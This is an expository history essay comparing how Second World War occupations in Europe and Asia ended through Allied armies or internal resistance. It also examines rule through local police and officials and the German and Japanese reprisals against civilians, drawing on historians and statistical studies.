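# Outside Liberation and Internal Resistance in Ending Second World War Occupations

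## Which countries were occupied and how each occupation ended

During the Second World War, the main Axis powers, Germany, Italy and Japan, conquered and occupied most of continental Europe and much of East and Southeast Asia. An occupation is rule by a foreign power whose armed forces hold the territory, whether that power governs directly or through a dependent local government. All these occupations had ended by late 1945. In most occupied countries, some people organised armed or unarmed resistance, while British, American, Soviet and other Allied armies fought the Axis from outside. How much the resistance and the Allied armies each contributed to ending the occupation varied considerably by country.

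Tönsmeyer (2023), in *Occupied Societies*, estimates that about 235 million people lived under German occupation, from northern Norway to Crete and from western France to Smolensk. For Southeast Asia, Huff (2020), in *World War II and Southeast Asia*, gives a population of 145 million and 4.5 million civilian deaths as a result of Japanese occupation. Together, these populations total about 380 million, excluding occupied China and Korea but including Thailand, which kept nominal independence as Japan's ally.

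Axis territory was largest in 1942. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe*, Germany had by then absorbed Austria, Luxembourg and parts of Czechoslovakia, Poland, France and Belgium. Its troops occupied Norway, Denmark, the rest of Belgium, northern France, Serbia, parts of Greece and vast areas of the Soviet Union. Italy held Albania and shared in the occupation of Yugoslavia and Greece. Even after the war had turned, Germany continued to occupy new territory. Between 1942 and 1944 its troops moved into southern France, central and northern Italy, Slovakia and Hungary, all of which had been under allied or dependent governments. In mid-1942 Japan controlled Manchuria, northern China, enclaves along the Chinese coast, nearly all of Southeast Asia and island groups far out in the Pacific.

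### Forms of rule

The Axis powers governed these territories in four main ways. One was annexation, in which the conqueror makes the land part of its own state, as Germany did with western Poland in 1939. International law treated annexation and military occupation differently. The Hague Convention of 1907 required an occupying army to keep order under the laws already in force, according to the French online encyclopedia EHNE, but annexation abolished those laws.

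Under military government, a general and his staff administered the territory. Germany governed northern and western France this way from 1940, with headquarters in Paris. The French government at Vichy, in the unoccupied south, could still legislate for the occupied zone, but only with German approval. In the Netherlands, Hitler instead appointed a civilian commissioner, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who supervised the Dutch civil service and answered to Hitler rather than to the army. An occupier could also rule through a dependent local government. In March 1940, defectors from the Chinese Nationalist government set up a regime in Nanjing. According to COTCA's *Japanese-occupied China*, it absorbed most of Japan's existing client governments and lasted until 1945.

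Few countries fit only one of these descriptions. France contained a de facto annexed area (Alsace and Moselle), a "forbidden zone" in the north, the main German zone, an Italian zone and, until November 1942, the unoccupied south. In Indochina, French officials loyal to Vichy continued to govern under Japanese supervision until March 1945. Denmark kept its king, government and army until the summer of 1943, when the Germans declared a state of siege.

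The form of rule affected how soon people resisted. Fabrice Grenard, in Chemins de mémoire's *Resistance in Europe*, finds that resistance began almost at once where Germany had destroyed the state, as in Poland. It began more slowly in France and Denmark because resisters first had to break with a national government that was still in office. Roshwald, in *Occupied*, contrasts the racial doctrine that shaped German policy with Japan's propaganda claim to be freeing fellow Asians from European empires, but he cautions against overstating the difference. Japanese troops met resistance with atrocities on an enormous scale, and both powers stripped their occupied lands ever more ruthlessly as the war went against them.

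### How nineteen occupations ended

The table gives the main dates for nineteen territories. "Fought through" means an army advanced across the country in battle, and "surrendered in place" means the garrison was still there and armed when it gave up.

| Country | Start | End | What ended it | First force into the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | May–June 1940 | August 1944 (Paris); May 1945 (last ports) | Allied armies fought through | French armoured division under American command, 24 August 1944, during a rising |
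| Belgium | May 1940 | September 1944 (Brussels); February 1945 (last areas) | Allied armies fought through | British troops, 3 September 1944 |
| Netherlands | May 1940 | May 1945 | Allied armies fought through the south and east; occupier surrendered in place in the west | Troops of the First Canadian Army, 7–8 May 1945 |
| Denmark | April 1940 | 5 May 1945 | Occupier surrendered in place | Danish resisters already in the city; British troops by air, 5 May 1945 |
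| Norway | April 1940 | 8 May 1945 | Occupier surrendered in place, except in the far north | Norwegian resisters already in the city; Allied mission, 8 May 1945 |
| Poland | September 1939 | Early 1945 | Red Army fought through | Polish troops under Soviet command, 17 January 1945 |
| Czechoslovakia | March 1939 | May 1945 | Allied armies, mainly Soviet, fought through | Red Army, 9 May 1945, four days into a rising |
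| Yugoslavia | April 1941 | May 1945 | Partisans and Red Army fought through | Partisans and Red Army together, 20 October 1944 |
| Albania | April 1939 (Italy); September 1943 (Germany) | November 1944 | Occupier withdrew under partisan attack | Albanian partisans, 17 November 1944 |
| Greece | April 1941 | October 1944 (mainland); May 1945 (Crete) | Occupier withdrew | Greek resisters already in the city; British troops within days |
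| Northern Italy | September 1943 | 2 May 1945 | Allied armies fought through, then occupier surrendered | Milan, as the main city: Italian partisans, late April 1945 |
| Soviet Belarus | June 1941 | July 1944 | Red Army fought through | Red Army, 3 July 1944 |
| Philippines | January–May 1942 | February 1945 (Manila); August–September 1945 (last areas) | American army fought through | American troops, 3 February 1945 |
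| Burma | Early 1942 | May 1945 (Rangoon); August 1945 (last areas) | British and Indian armies fought through | Indian troops landing from the sea, 3 May 1945 |
| Malaya | December 1941 | September 1945 | Occupier surrendered in place | British-led forces, September 1945 |
| Indonesia | March 1942 | August–September 1945 | Occupier surrendered in place | British and Indian troops, September 1945, after a declaration of independence |
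| Vietnam | September 1940 | August–September 1945 | Occupier surrendered in place | Viet Minh, 19 August 1945 |
| Korea | 1910 | August–September 1945 | Occupier surrendered in place; Red Army fought in the north-east | American troops (Seoul), 9 September 1945 |
| Occupied China | July 1937 | August–September 1945 | Occupier surrendered in place; Red Army fought through Manchuria | Nationalist Chinese troops (Nanjing), flown in after the surrender |

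If the Netherlands is classified by what happened in its capital, eight of these occupations ended when an Allied army fought its way through the country, and another eight ended when the garrison surrendered in place. The other three cases are Greece, where the Germans withdrew, and Yugoslavia and Albania, which came closest to liberating themselves.

The last column does not reliably show who removed the occupier. By Huff's account, the Viet Minh, the communist-led Vietnamese independence movement, took control of Hanoi with at most 900 men and far fewer rifles. Japan had announced its surrender four days earlier, and the much stronger Japanese garrison in the city did not try to stop them. Partisans held Milan before any Americans arrived, but the German front south of the city had just collapsed under an Allied offensive.

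### Why nineteen cases are not nineteen tests

The nineteen cases in the table are not independent, so counting how often an outside army proved decisive would mean very little. Two national defeats, Germany's and Japan's, ended almost all of the occupations. The armies that reached Paris and, ten days later, Brussels had come from the same Normandy beaches. The Red Army took Minsk, Warsaw and Prague in one long advance. When it entered the Balkans in the autumn of 1944, it threatened to cut off the German forces further south, which then pulled out of Greece and Albania within weeks of each other. German garrisons in Denmark, Norway and the western Netherlands all surrendered between 5 and 8 May 1945. Those three countries had quite different regimes and resistance movements of different strength, so local conditions can hardly explain why the dates are so close.

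The resistance movements were not independent of one another either. Communists across Europe turned to outright resistance when Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. The Axis defeats at El Alamein and Stalingrad persuaded many others, in every occupied country at about the same time, that Germany might lose. Germany also took methods it had used in one occupied country and applied them in others. Kochanski (2022), in *Resistance*, suggests that the severe repression in western Europe in early 1944 extended what Germany had long been doing in the east. She also points out that the occupied peoples, cut off from each other, had to learn the same lessons separately, and that only Germany could learn from all of them.

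The evidence is therefore closer to two large cases with many local variations than to nineteen small cases. Comparing the variations can still show what resisters added in one place and not in another, and whether a strong movement changed the date, toll or political result of a liberation that was coming anyway. But because an outside army came in nearly all of them, they can't show how often resistance succeeds without one.

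Most of the occupations in the table lasted between three and six years, and nobody can know what their resistance movements might have done with fifteen. Korea is a partial exception, though only a single case. Japan had ruled it for three decades before the Pacific war began, and Roshwald describes Japanese expansion before 1937 as a period when repression was effective and colonial elites were co-opted. No Korean movement dislodged the Japanese before the Allies defeated them.

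### Four questions for every case

People often use the word "liberation" without separating four questions: whose force removed the occupier, why the occupier left when it did, where the resisters got their arms, and who governed afterwards. The answers need not match, even within one country.

In Greece, the Germans left Athens in October 1944 because of the Soviet advance to their north; no army drove them out of the city. The largest Greek resistance army had obtained its weapons partly from Britain and partly from Italian troops it disarmed after Italy surrendered in 1943. The government that took office had returned from exile with British support, and within two months British soldiers were fighting the resistance army in the streets of Athens.

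### Resistance, self-liberation and outside power

The answer to the first question depends on how resistance is defined. Here it means organised action, armed or unarmed, by people under occupation against the occupier. This leaves out the German opposition to Hitler, which Kochanski also excludes because nobody had invaded or occupied Germany. Tönsmeyer questions the terms themselves, arguing that "resistance" and "collaboration" are labels post-war societies used to describe themselves, and that they obscure the wide range of everyday dealings between occupiers and occupied. Her warning is fair when the words are used to sort whole populations, but it applies less when "resistance" refers only to particular acts, such as blowing up a bridge or printing an illegal newspaper.

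Self-liberation is the removal of an occupier mainly by forces raised inside the occupied country. An outside power is a state or army beyond the occupier's control that can fight from its own territory. Such a power can belong to the same country as the occupied territory. The division that entered Paris was French, but it had formed in Africa, carried American equipment and crossed from England. Belarus was part of the Soviet Union, but the Red Army fought from land that Germany had never taken. The Chinese Nationalists held a large unoccupied part of China throughout the war. All three count as outside forces because the occupier could not police the places where they recruited, trained and rearmed.

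### How many people resisted

Estimates of participation in organised resistance in western Europe usually range from one to three per cent of the population, with some as high as five per cent for Belgium. The historian François Marcot has suggested that France had about 200,000 activists and a further 300,000 people with substantial involvement, together a little over one per cent of the population. In Poland, the Home Army, the main underground force, had some 400,000 members in late 1943, or about one per cent of the pre-war population. Some figures for Poland are as high as 10 or 15 per cent, but it is hard to find a basis for them, and they must rest on a much looser definition of membership. Grenard puts the total number of Soviet partisans over three years of fighting at up to 500,000.

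All of these numbers are rough estimates. Secret organisations kept few lists, and post-war governments had reasons to count generously. The numbers also depend on the date. One estimate for Italy rises from about 100,000 partisans in August 1944 to more than 250,000 at the final insurrection in April 1945. Figures for Japanese-occupied Asia are even harder to compare. Huff describes guerrillas active in the countryside, especially in Malaya and the Philippines, while the cities stayed quiet under tight control and the threat of torture.

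Historians also disagree about whom to count as part of the Resistance. *Revisiting the historiography of the Resistance* (Andrieu, 2022) describes this dispute for France. Olivier Wieviorka counts members of organised groups and finds an isolated minority, whereas Andrieu holds that the groups could not have survived without much wider help. Her evidence includes the roughly 34,000 people in France whom the British and Americans recognised after the war for helping Allied servicemen. She also describes a British bomber that came down off the Breton coast in September 1941. Local people fed, hid and moved its three airmen for six weeks before the Germans caught them in Nantes. A German court later tried 28 people for this and similar help, thirteen of whom had directly assisted these three men. A membership count could easily miss several of the thirteen, who included farmers, a schoolteacher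 and a physiotherapist.

Even on Andrieu's wider view, helpers on this scale were far fewer than the people who did nothing a court could punish. Kochanski calls the number of overt resisters "minuscule" even between mid-1941 and September 1943, though she thinks the wider population was growing more sympathetic by then. In the first years of the war, she writes, most people had chosen neither to resist nor to collaborate and were waiting to see who would win.

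## How occupiers governed through local police and civil servants

Germany governed western Europe with very few administrators of its own, who set targets and checked results. Civil servants and police who had served the previous government did most of the work. In 1941 Werner Best, an SS lawyer who headed the civil side of the German military administration in Paris, compared how Germany was running several occupied countries. The table gives the approximate staff figures usually quoted for that year, with rough numbers for the local police.

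| Country | German administrators | Inhabitants per German administrator | Local police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 90 | 43,000 | 10,000 (1944) |
| France (occupied zone) | 1,500 | 15,000 | 100,000, including gendarmes, in both zones (1942) |
| Netherlands | 1,600 | 5,500 | More than 10,000 |
| Norway | 800 | 3,700 | Several thousand |

These figures make German rule look lighter than it was, because they leave out soldiers and German police. Norway had about three million people, and by the end of the war more than 300,000 German troops were stationed there, mainly to repel an Allied landing. But a coastal garrison could not easily find a particular person in Oslo or judge how much grain a farm could spare. The Germans needed local officials for these tasks, and there were many, with some 200,000 public employees in the Netherlands alone.

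### From a German demand to an arrest or a levy

A German supervisor usually asked a national ministry for a result, such as a number of workers or a tonnage of meat. The ministry turned the demand into its own regulation or circular. In France, this went to the prefects, who represented the state in each department, and then to the mayors. Clerks took names and addresses from the population register, and local police delivered summonses or made arrests. A French gendarme therefore got his orders in French from his usual superior, often under a French law, and might never meet a German.

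Germany relied on French officials and police to draft French workers. Fritz Sauckel, who recruited foreign labour for Germany, put his demands to the French government, which in February 1943 made young men liable for compulsory work. Town halls listed the men born in the relevant years, officials summoned them, and gendarmes looked for those who stayed away. The draft depended on paper records. On 25 February 1944 the resister Léo Hamon and five others broke into the Ministry of Labour in Paris and, according to Chemins de mémoire, burned most of the files on 200,000 school leavers whom the authorities were likely to send to Germany that year.

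Food levies followed much the same route. The agriculture ministry divided the German requirement among the departments, and each prefect divided his department's share among the communes (the smallest French local authorities). The mayor often had to decide what each farm would supply, and his knowledge of who kept cattle made him useful to the occupier.

The Netherlands had unusually good population records. Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of the population registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. When the Germans ordered Jews to register in January 1941, Dutch municipal offices collected about 160,000 forms, including those of people with only one or two Jewish grandparents.

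Denmark had no formal occupation authority, as the French prosecutors explained at Nuremberg (transcript, Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project). German demands reached the Danish government through diplomats. The German-language study *Dänemark* reports that high unemployment still allowed Germany to recruit around 100,000 workers there by October 1942.

### The Paris round-up of July 1942

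The arrest of Jews in Paris on 16 and 17 July 1942 shows how the Germans relied on French officials and police. In June the SS planned to deport tens of thousands of Jews from France to Auschwitz, but it had only a few thousand German police in the country and needed French help. On 2 July René Bousquet, the head of the French police, met the SS commanders Carl Oberg and Helmut Knochen and agreed that French police would arrest foreign and stateless Jews in both zones. In return, the Germans agreed to exempt Jews with French citizenship for the time being. Marshal Pétain, the head of the Vichy state, and Pierre Laval, his prime minister, accepted the arrangement.

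French and German officials then settled the details under Theodor Dannecker, who represented Adolf Eichmann's deportation office in Paris. The Paris police already had a card index of Jews, which the police official André Tulard had built from a census the Germans ordered in the autumn of 1940. Nearly 150,000 people in the Paris area had registered for that census. Tulard's staff now pulled about 27,400 cards for adults of the chosen nationalities. Émile Hennequin, the director of the municipal police, issued written instructions telling the arrest teams to work quickly and without discussion, and to make sure the gas and electricity were off before leaving a flat.

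About 4,500 French police carried out the arrests, with almost no Germans present. They took 13,152 people: 3,118 men, 5,919 women and 4,115 children. Earlier round-ups had taken only men, which helps explain why so many men had gone into hiding and left their families at home. Leaflets and rumours had also spread, and some police officers warned people on their lists. The police caught about 9,000 adults, a third of the number listed on the cards.

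The police took single people and couples without children to the camp at Drancy, north-east of Paris. They held more than 8,000 others, all in families with children, in a cycling stadium, the Vélodrome d'Hiver, for several days with hardly any food or water. The families then went to camps south of Paris, where French gendarmes separated most of the mothers from their younger children. The Germans had originally asked only for people over sixteen. Laval proposed that families deported from the unoccupied zone should take their children with them, and added that the children in the occupied zone did not interest him. Officials in Berlin approved the deportation of children only after the Paris arrests. The Germans murdered nearly all of these families at Auschwitz.

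Bousquet's bargain delayed the deportation of many French citizens, but it also gave the SS a police force large enough for the operation. In the following weeks Vichy handed over about 10,000 more Jews from the unoccupied zone, where Germany had no troops to arrest them.

### Direct rule in Poland

No national government remained in Poland to bargain with Germany. Germany annexed part of its share of the country and put most of the rest, which it called the General Government, under a German governor-general, Hans Frank. Germans filled the posts that prefects and ministers held in France. Frank's office in Kraków gave orders to German district governors, who gave orders to a German chief in each county.

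Even so, the Germans relied on Poles. Below the county chief, Polish mayors and village heads had to supply quotas of grain and labourers. The Germans also ordered pre-war policemen back to work under threat of severe punishment, and this force, called the Blue Police after its uniform, grew to more than 12,000 men under German command. Poland lacked senior national officials who could negotiate, delay or make German orders look lawful. The Germans used violence instead, and could imprison or kill a village head who missed his quota.

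### Why officials stayed at their posts

Many Dutch officials stayed because their government had told them to. The chapter *Initial Choices and Conditions* describes the *Aanwijzingen*, guidelines the Dutch cabinet drew up in 1937 in case of invasion. The monarch and ministers would go abroad and carry on the war, while the secretaries-general, the top civil servants in each ministry, would keep the administration running "in the interests of the population". The plan followed the Hague Convention's rules on military occupation.

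The plan's weakness was that its phrase about the population's interests left each official to judge when his work had begun to do more harm than good. The plan did not list orders that officials should refuse. In October 1940 the Germans required Dutch public employees to declare whether they were Jewish. Nearly all signed, and the Germans soon removed the Jewish employees from their posts.

Danish officials had a similar problem. EHRI's *Danish Reports* describe how Danes gradually came to accept cooperation they had thought unacceptable in April 1940. In June 1941, for example, Danish police arrested about 300 communists at Germany's request, although the Danish constitution protected their party. Each step looked too small to justify giving up what cooperation still seemed to protect.

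Fear of worse rule was a serious argument for staying in office. Officials who resigned could expect a German or a local Nazi to replace them, and those who stayed could point to Poland as the alternative. But this argument can justify staying in almost any circumstances, since a worse replacement is nearly always available. Officials who stayed also kept their salaries and pensions, and from the outside it is often impossible to tell whether they were protecting people or their own careers.

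Others believed in their work, though not all of them liked Germany. Bowles (2005), reviewing Simon Kitson's history of Vichy counter-intelligence, reports that French services arrested roughly 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942. Many of the officers were strongly anti-German, but they were defending Vichy's sovereignty, and Kitson concludes that they did more to support state collaboration than to help the Resistance. Germany wanted Vichy to be too weak to affect the war but strong enough to suppress dissent.

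### When officials stopped obeying

Some local officials refused German orders while Germany still seemed to be winning. In June 1942 the mayors of greater Brussels declined to hand out the yellow stars that the Germans were forcing Jews to wear, so the Germans had to do it themselves. Antwerp's police helped to round up Jews two months later. The contrast suggests that local leaders had some freedom to refuse even then, and that few used it.

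Local police broke with the occupiers on a larger scale after Stalingrad. In Norway the police officer Gunnar Eilifsen refused in August 1943 to arrest young women who had not reported for labour service. The Germans and the Norwegian collaborationist government had him shot, then arrested hundreds of other policemen whose loyalty they doubted. French gendarmes became steadily less willing to chase men avoiding the labour draft, and in the summer of 1944 many deserted to the Resistance. The Paris police, who had rounded up Jews two years earlier, went on strike on 15 August 1944, after the Allied armies had broken out of Normandy, and seized their own headquarters four days later.

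Sabotage on the French railways in 1944 came alongside slowdowns and strikes. The historian Christian Chevandier finds that German drivers and stokers got a few trains out of Paris in early August, mainly the last deportation transports. In northern France, a strike from 25 August stopped almost all traffic, and the Germans could not replace the French staff.

The Germans no longer trusted Denmark's police, although the police had not deserted en masse. On 19 September 1944, the Germans dissolved the force and deported about 2,000 of its members to concentration camps. The rest of the administration lasted longer. Senior civil servants kept running the ministries even after the Danish government stepped down in August 1943, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Denmark under German Occupation*.

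Mass disobedience by police mostly came after the war turned against Germany, but Germany's growing demands also help explain it. The labour draft threatened ordinary French families, whereas the arrests of July 1942 had fallen on foreigners with few defenders. Allied fighting also contributed to the draft, because Germany needed so much foreign labour partly to replace the men it was losing in the war against the Soviet Union.

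### Did delegated rule reduce resistance?

Delegation meant that Germany needed fewer of its own staff. It is harder to establish whether it also made people less likely to resist, because occupiers tend to delegate in places that are already quiet. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) tried to avoid this problem by comparing communes on either side of the 1940 demarcation line, which separated the German-run part of France from the part run by Vichy. If the line's exact course was arbitrary, communes just north of it should have resembled those just south of it in everything except who governed them.

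They used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates how resistance changed with distance from the line on each side and then measures the gap between the two estimates at the line. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attributed this to co-optation, arguing that political groups with a share in governing were less likely to resist, while violence was greater where excluded groups were strong.

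The demarcation line cut through prefectures and police districts, the Germans kept altering it locally, and Vichy learned its exact route only at the end of 1941 (Chemins de mémoire, *La ligne de démarcation*). Kocher and Monteiro (2016) nevertheless argued in *Lines of Demarcation* that its course was not arbitrary with respect to sabotage, because the Germans had drawn it partly to keep strategic railways under their own control, and saboteurs attacked railways. Among communes within 20 kilometres of the line, the average distance to a double-track railway was 3.6 kilometres on the German side and 11.7 on the Vichy side.

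To compare similar communes, they divided the 1,548 communes in four departments crossed by the demarcation line into those with a double-track railway and those without. The next table gives the average number of sabotage events per commune. It uses Ferwerda and Miller's own count and leaves out the communes that the demarcation line ran through.

| Zone | Without double-track railway | With double-track railway |
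|---|---|---|
| German-run | 0.13 | 1.81 |
| Vichy-run | 0.13 | 2.07 |

A railway made a very large difference in both zones. Among communes matched in this way, the zone made almost no difference, and the gap between 1.81 and 2.07 could easily be chance. The pattern also holds for sabotage before the Normandy landings, so attacks timed to help the invasion do not fully explain it.

The two sides also disagreed about the statistics. Ferwerda and Miller had to drop communes that the line ran through, because nobody could tell which side the sabotage had happened on. Kocher and Monteiro point out that this removed 106 of the 119 communes centred within 2.5 kilometres of the line, leaving little evidence where it matters most for the method. They therefore preferred a simple comparison of averages. When they ran the original kind of regression with railways included, 45 of 50 estimates showed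 no significant effect of the zone. Ferwerda and Miller defended their result in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*.

The railway explanation is more convincing for sabotage, but it does not prove that delegation had no effect. Only 31 communes within five kilometres of the demarcation line had a double-track railway and could be assigned to a zone. Among them, sabotage was higher on the German side, at 3.4 events against 2.3, but with so few cases the difference means little. French prefects and police also worked on both sides of the line, and German troops occupied the south from November 1942. The comparison is therefore between closer and looser German supervision of the same French state, a much smaller contrast than the one between Denmark and Poland.

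### Why French nationalism did not produce mass resistance

*Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) uses the case of France to argue that a strongly nationalist country does not always resist a foreign occupier. Resisters and collaborators were both nationalists, so nationalism cannot explain why people chose one or the other. The paper instead explains their choices by the expected course of the war and rivalries within France. Right-wing nationalists thought Germany would win and saw collaboration as a chance to suppress the French Left. By persecuting the Left, they also drove some of its members into resistance.

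The French cabinet's debates in June 1940 fit this account. Paul Reynaud, the prime minister, wanted to continue the war from the colonies and cited the Dutch government's departure as a precedent. Pétain answered that leaving France would be desertion, and General Maxime Weygand, the army's commander, considered a military surrender without an armistice an insult to the army's honour. All three men claimed to be defending the nation. Reynaud lost the argument and resigned, and Pétain asked for an armistice.

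Later, unfinished work on local violence points to the same conclusion. *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, by Monteiro and Kocher, describes a database drawn from about 160,000 file cards that French historians compiled after the war. Its preliminary finding is that both German repression and French resistance varied with the local strength of political extremists on the left and right.

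## Reprisals and collective punishment

A reprisal is punishment of people who did not commit an act of resistance, meant to deter further acts. Local police could arrest a person whose name they had, but had much more trouble finding whoever had blown up a railway at night, especially if the neighbours kept quiet, so the Germans and the Japanese often punished the neighbours instead. According to EHNE, German armies had shot hostages and destroyed villages in response to civilian risings in 1870–71 and earlier, and regarded this as a necessity of war.

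### How reprisals were meant to work

The occupier tried to deter attacks by punishing the resisters' neighbours. A man willing to risk his own life might hesitate if he expected the Germans to shoot fifty people from his village. The threat also gave his neighbours a reason to turn him away or report him. For it to work, people had to believe they would be safe as long as nobody attacked, and they needed some way to stop the attackers.

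When soldiers burned a village that had sheltered nobody, the survivors learned that staying passive did not protect them. Joining the partisans, who had rifles, could then seem safer. Reprisals also discredited local officials who had defended cooperation as a way of saving lives. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, argues that violence against people targeted for belonging to a group, regardless of what they did as individuals, is counterproductive under quite common conditions.

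Occupiers used collective punishment partly because they lacked information. Zhukov (2017), in *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, points out that an army with reliable informers can arrest particular people, while one without them must either do nothing or strike at many people in the hope of hitting a few enemies.

### Serbia in the autumn of 1941

Tito's communist-led Partisans began an uprising in Serbia in July 1941. Some Chetniks, royalist guerrillas under Colonel Draža Mihailović, soon joined it. Germany had only a few weak divisions in the country. In September Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the German armed forces high command, told commanders to treat every attack as communist in origin and to execute 50 to 100 communists for each German soldier killed. Hitler put General Franz Böhme in charge of suppressing the revolt. In a message to his troops, Böhme emphasized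 revenge, including for the First World War. "You are the avengers of these dead," he wrote, in a passage that prosecutors later read at Nuremberg (Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project).

Böhme adopted the higher figure. DW reports that the Germans set quotas of 100 Serbian civilians for each soldier killed and 50 for each one wounded. On 4 October he ordered the shooting of 2,100 prisoners for 21 dead soldiers. Most of the victims were Jews and Roma from camps at Šabac and Belgrade, who could not have carried out or prevented the attack. The shootings made little sense as deterrence and were part of the Holocaust in Serbia.

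In mid-October Partisans and Chetniks together attacked the German garrison at Kraljevo. According to *Kraljevo massacre*, they killed ten soldiers and wounded fourteen, so the quotas required 1,700 executions. The Germans reported shooting 1,736 men and 19 women over the following days. The dead included factory workers whom the Germans suspected of sabotage.

Troops carried out the reprisal at Kragujevac on 21 October although no attack had taken place in the town. Guerrillas had killed ten soldiers and wounded 26 on a road some distance away, so the reprisal quota was 2,300. The troops could not find enough communists, Jews and prisoners to fill it, so they also took men from streets and workplaces, and older pupils and their teachers from a secondary school. Historians now usually put the dead in and around the town at nearly 2,800.

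Mihailović concluded that active resistance was futile while the Germans were so much stronger, and that killing a few of them would only lead to the deaths of many Serbs. He wanted to save his forces until the Allies were near. Tito's Partisans kept attacking because their leaders wanted to help the Soviet Union at once and expected people who had lost their homes to join them. Within weeks the two movements were fighting each other.

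Events in Serbia at first seemed to favour Mihailović. By December the Germans had driven out the main Partisan force, and the revolt did not recover its former scale until 1944. But the Germans had also brought in two full-strength divisions, so reprisals alone do not explain the revolt's decline. The Partisans recovered in Bosnia and Croatia, where the Ustasha, the fascist movement that the Axis had put in power, was murdering Serbs whether or not they resisted. According to the Nuremberg prosecutors, the Partisans had almost 100,000 fighters by the end of 1942.

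Waiting did not reliably protect Mihailović's supporters. In February 1943 the Germans halved their reprisal quotas to 50 hostages for each German killed and 25 for each one wounded, and added a quota of ten for each Serbian official murdered. In August 1943 unknown attackers killed two soldiers and wounded two more near Požarevac. The German commander could not tell which movement was responsible, so he ordered 75 communists and 75 followers of Mihailović executed. Identifying the attacker did not always prevent reprisals. At Mladenovac in December 1942 a young woman shot two officers and then herself, and the Germans shot 50 other people the next day.

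The Germans kept detailed accounts of these killings. In April 1942 General Walter Kuntze, the commander in the Balkans, reported 21,809 people killed in retaliation since the previous September, almost twice as many as were killed in battle. DW puts the number killed as "atonement" for German losses at 80,000 or more.

### Lidice, Rome, Oradour and Panjiayu

The four cases in the table are among the best known elsewhere. The figure for Panjiayu comes from Chinese accounts.

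| Place | Date | Occasion | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panjiayu, north China | 25 January 1941 | Japanese troops suspected the village of supporting communist guerrillas | About 1,230 |
| Lidice, Bohemia | 10 June 1942 | Agents sent from Britain had killed Reinhard Heydrich, the acting German governor | 340, including 88 children, most of whom the Germans gassed later |
| Ardeatine Caves, Rome | 24 March 1944 | A partisan bomb had killed 33 German policemen | 335 |
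| Oradour-sur-Glane, France | 10 June 1944 | Resisters were attacking German forces in the region, but not in the village | 643 |

Lidice had no part in Heydrich's assassination. Czech resisters who learned of the plan to kill him had asked the exiled government in London to cancel it because they expected mass reprisals. The government went ahead, and Czechs at home suffered the consequences. In the following weeks the Germans shot many more Czechs and broke up much of the underground, which stayed weak for most of the war. Terror helped suppress resistance there, alongside ordinary police arrests.

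In Rome the Germans set out to kill ten people for every German killed in a bombing, and in their haste took five too many. Most of the victims came from prisons, and 75 were Jews. The Germans announced the reprisal only after carrying it out, so nobody could have prevented it by handing over the bombers.

Orders from above made such killings more likely in the west in 1944. Bretagne Culture Diversité's *German Repression, Summer 1944* notes that German round-ups and killings in France had rarely affected the general population before that summer. In February Field Marshal Hugo Sperrle ordered troops to answer attacks with the greatest violence and threatened to punish lenient officers, which gave even those who doubted that burning a village would help a personal reason to do it. Gotica Toscana's *War on Civilians* traces a series of massacres in Italy to orders of 17 June and 11 July that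 permitted collective reprisals.

### From shooting hostages to clearing districts

Shooting hostages was of little use where partisans controlled whole districts. General Rudolf Lüters, the German commander in Croatia, complained that reprisals caught the innocent because the guilty had already fled to the woods. He suggested treating captured partisans fairly so that others might desert, but his superiors ignored him.

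In the occupied Soviet Union, the German army turned to large encirclements. Troops swept through a surrounded district and killed or removed the people who might feed the partisans. Shepherd's *Wehrmacht Security Regiments and Soviet Partisans* describes how, from 1942, German and allied units ravaged "bandit areas" with economic inspectors beside them. The inspectors were there because Germany wanted food and labour as well as security. The need for workers sometimes restrained the killing, but survivors could still lose their homes and food.

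Operation Cottbus, in northern Belarus, lasted from 20 May to 24 June 1943. The official German count was 6,087 people killed in battle and 3,709 executed, against 59 German dead. The troops also took away about 6,000 people for forced labour.

These figures come to 166 local dead for every German. Even for those reportedly killed in battle, the ratio was about 100 to one, which is hard to believe if they were armed men defending forests they knew well. The German total leaves out losses among local auxiliaries, but the captured weapons also suggest that many of the dead were unarmed. The troops took about 950 weapons, one for every ten dead. An interim count listed 492 rifles from 4,500 dead, and Zhukov infers from this that 89 per cent were unarmed peasants. Partisans could carry off a fallen comrade's rifle, so the true share may be lower. Still, Wilhelm Kube, the German civilian head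 of occupied Belarus, also thought that many of the dead must have been peasants. One later estimate, which allows for units missing from the count, is that at least 20,000 people died.

About 1.7 to 2.1 million people from Belarus, or 19 to 22 per cent of the population, died in the war, according to the historian Franziska Exeler in Review of Democracy's *Ambiguous Tests of Loyalty* (2022). At least 700,000 were Red Army soldiers. Nearly all the others were civilians, including the Jews, whom Germany set out to murder regardless of partisan activity.

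### Statistical studies of reprisals

It is hard to measure whether reprisals reduced later attacks, because occupiers often struck hardest where resistance was already strong. A simple comparison could make reprisals appear to cause resistance even if they had no effect.

Histories based on individual cases have a similar problem. At the Bettola inn in northern Italy, German soldiers shot 32 people on 24 June 1944 after partisans failed to blow up a nearby bridge. NS-Täter in Italien's *Repression from Two Sides* concludes that such massacres drove more and more young people into the resistance. That is plausible, but the killing peaked in the same summer that the Allies advanced beyond Rome, and many young men were also avoiding service in Mussolini's forces, so it is hard to know how many would have joined without the massacres.

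*The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2024) provides the closest statistical test. In September 1943 Germany took direct control of two zones in north-eastern Italy, while Mussolini's dependent government kept the rest of the north. The paper compares municipalities just inside the zones with those just outside, using the same kind of border design as Ferwerda and Miller's study of France. Incidents of Nazi violence were 1.4 standard deviations higher inside the zones, a large gap relative to the usual variation between municipalities, but there was no detectable difference in partisan activity.

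The comparison depends, as it did in France, on whether the border's course was arbitrary. Pre-war votes and the shares of German and Slav inhabitants did not change sharply at the border, which is some evidence that it was. But the number of reprisals did not differ across the border, so the extra violence must have been mostly of other kinds. Direct German rule also changed other things besides the level of violence. And a finding of no difference could hide opposite effects if fear kept some people at home while anger led others to join the partisans.

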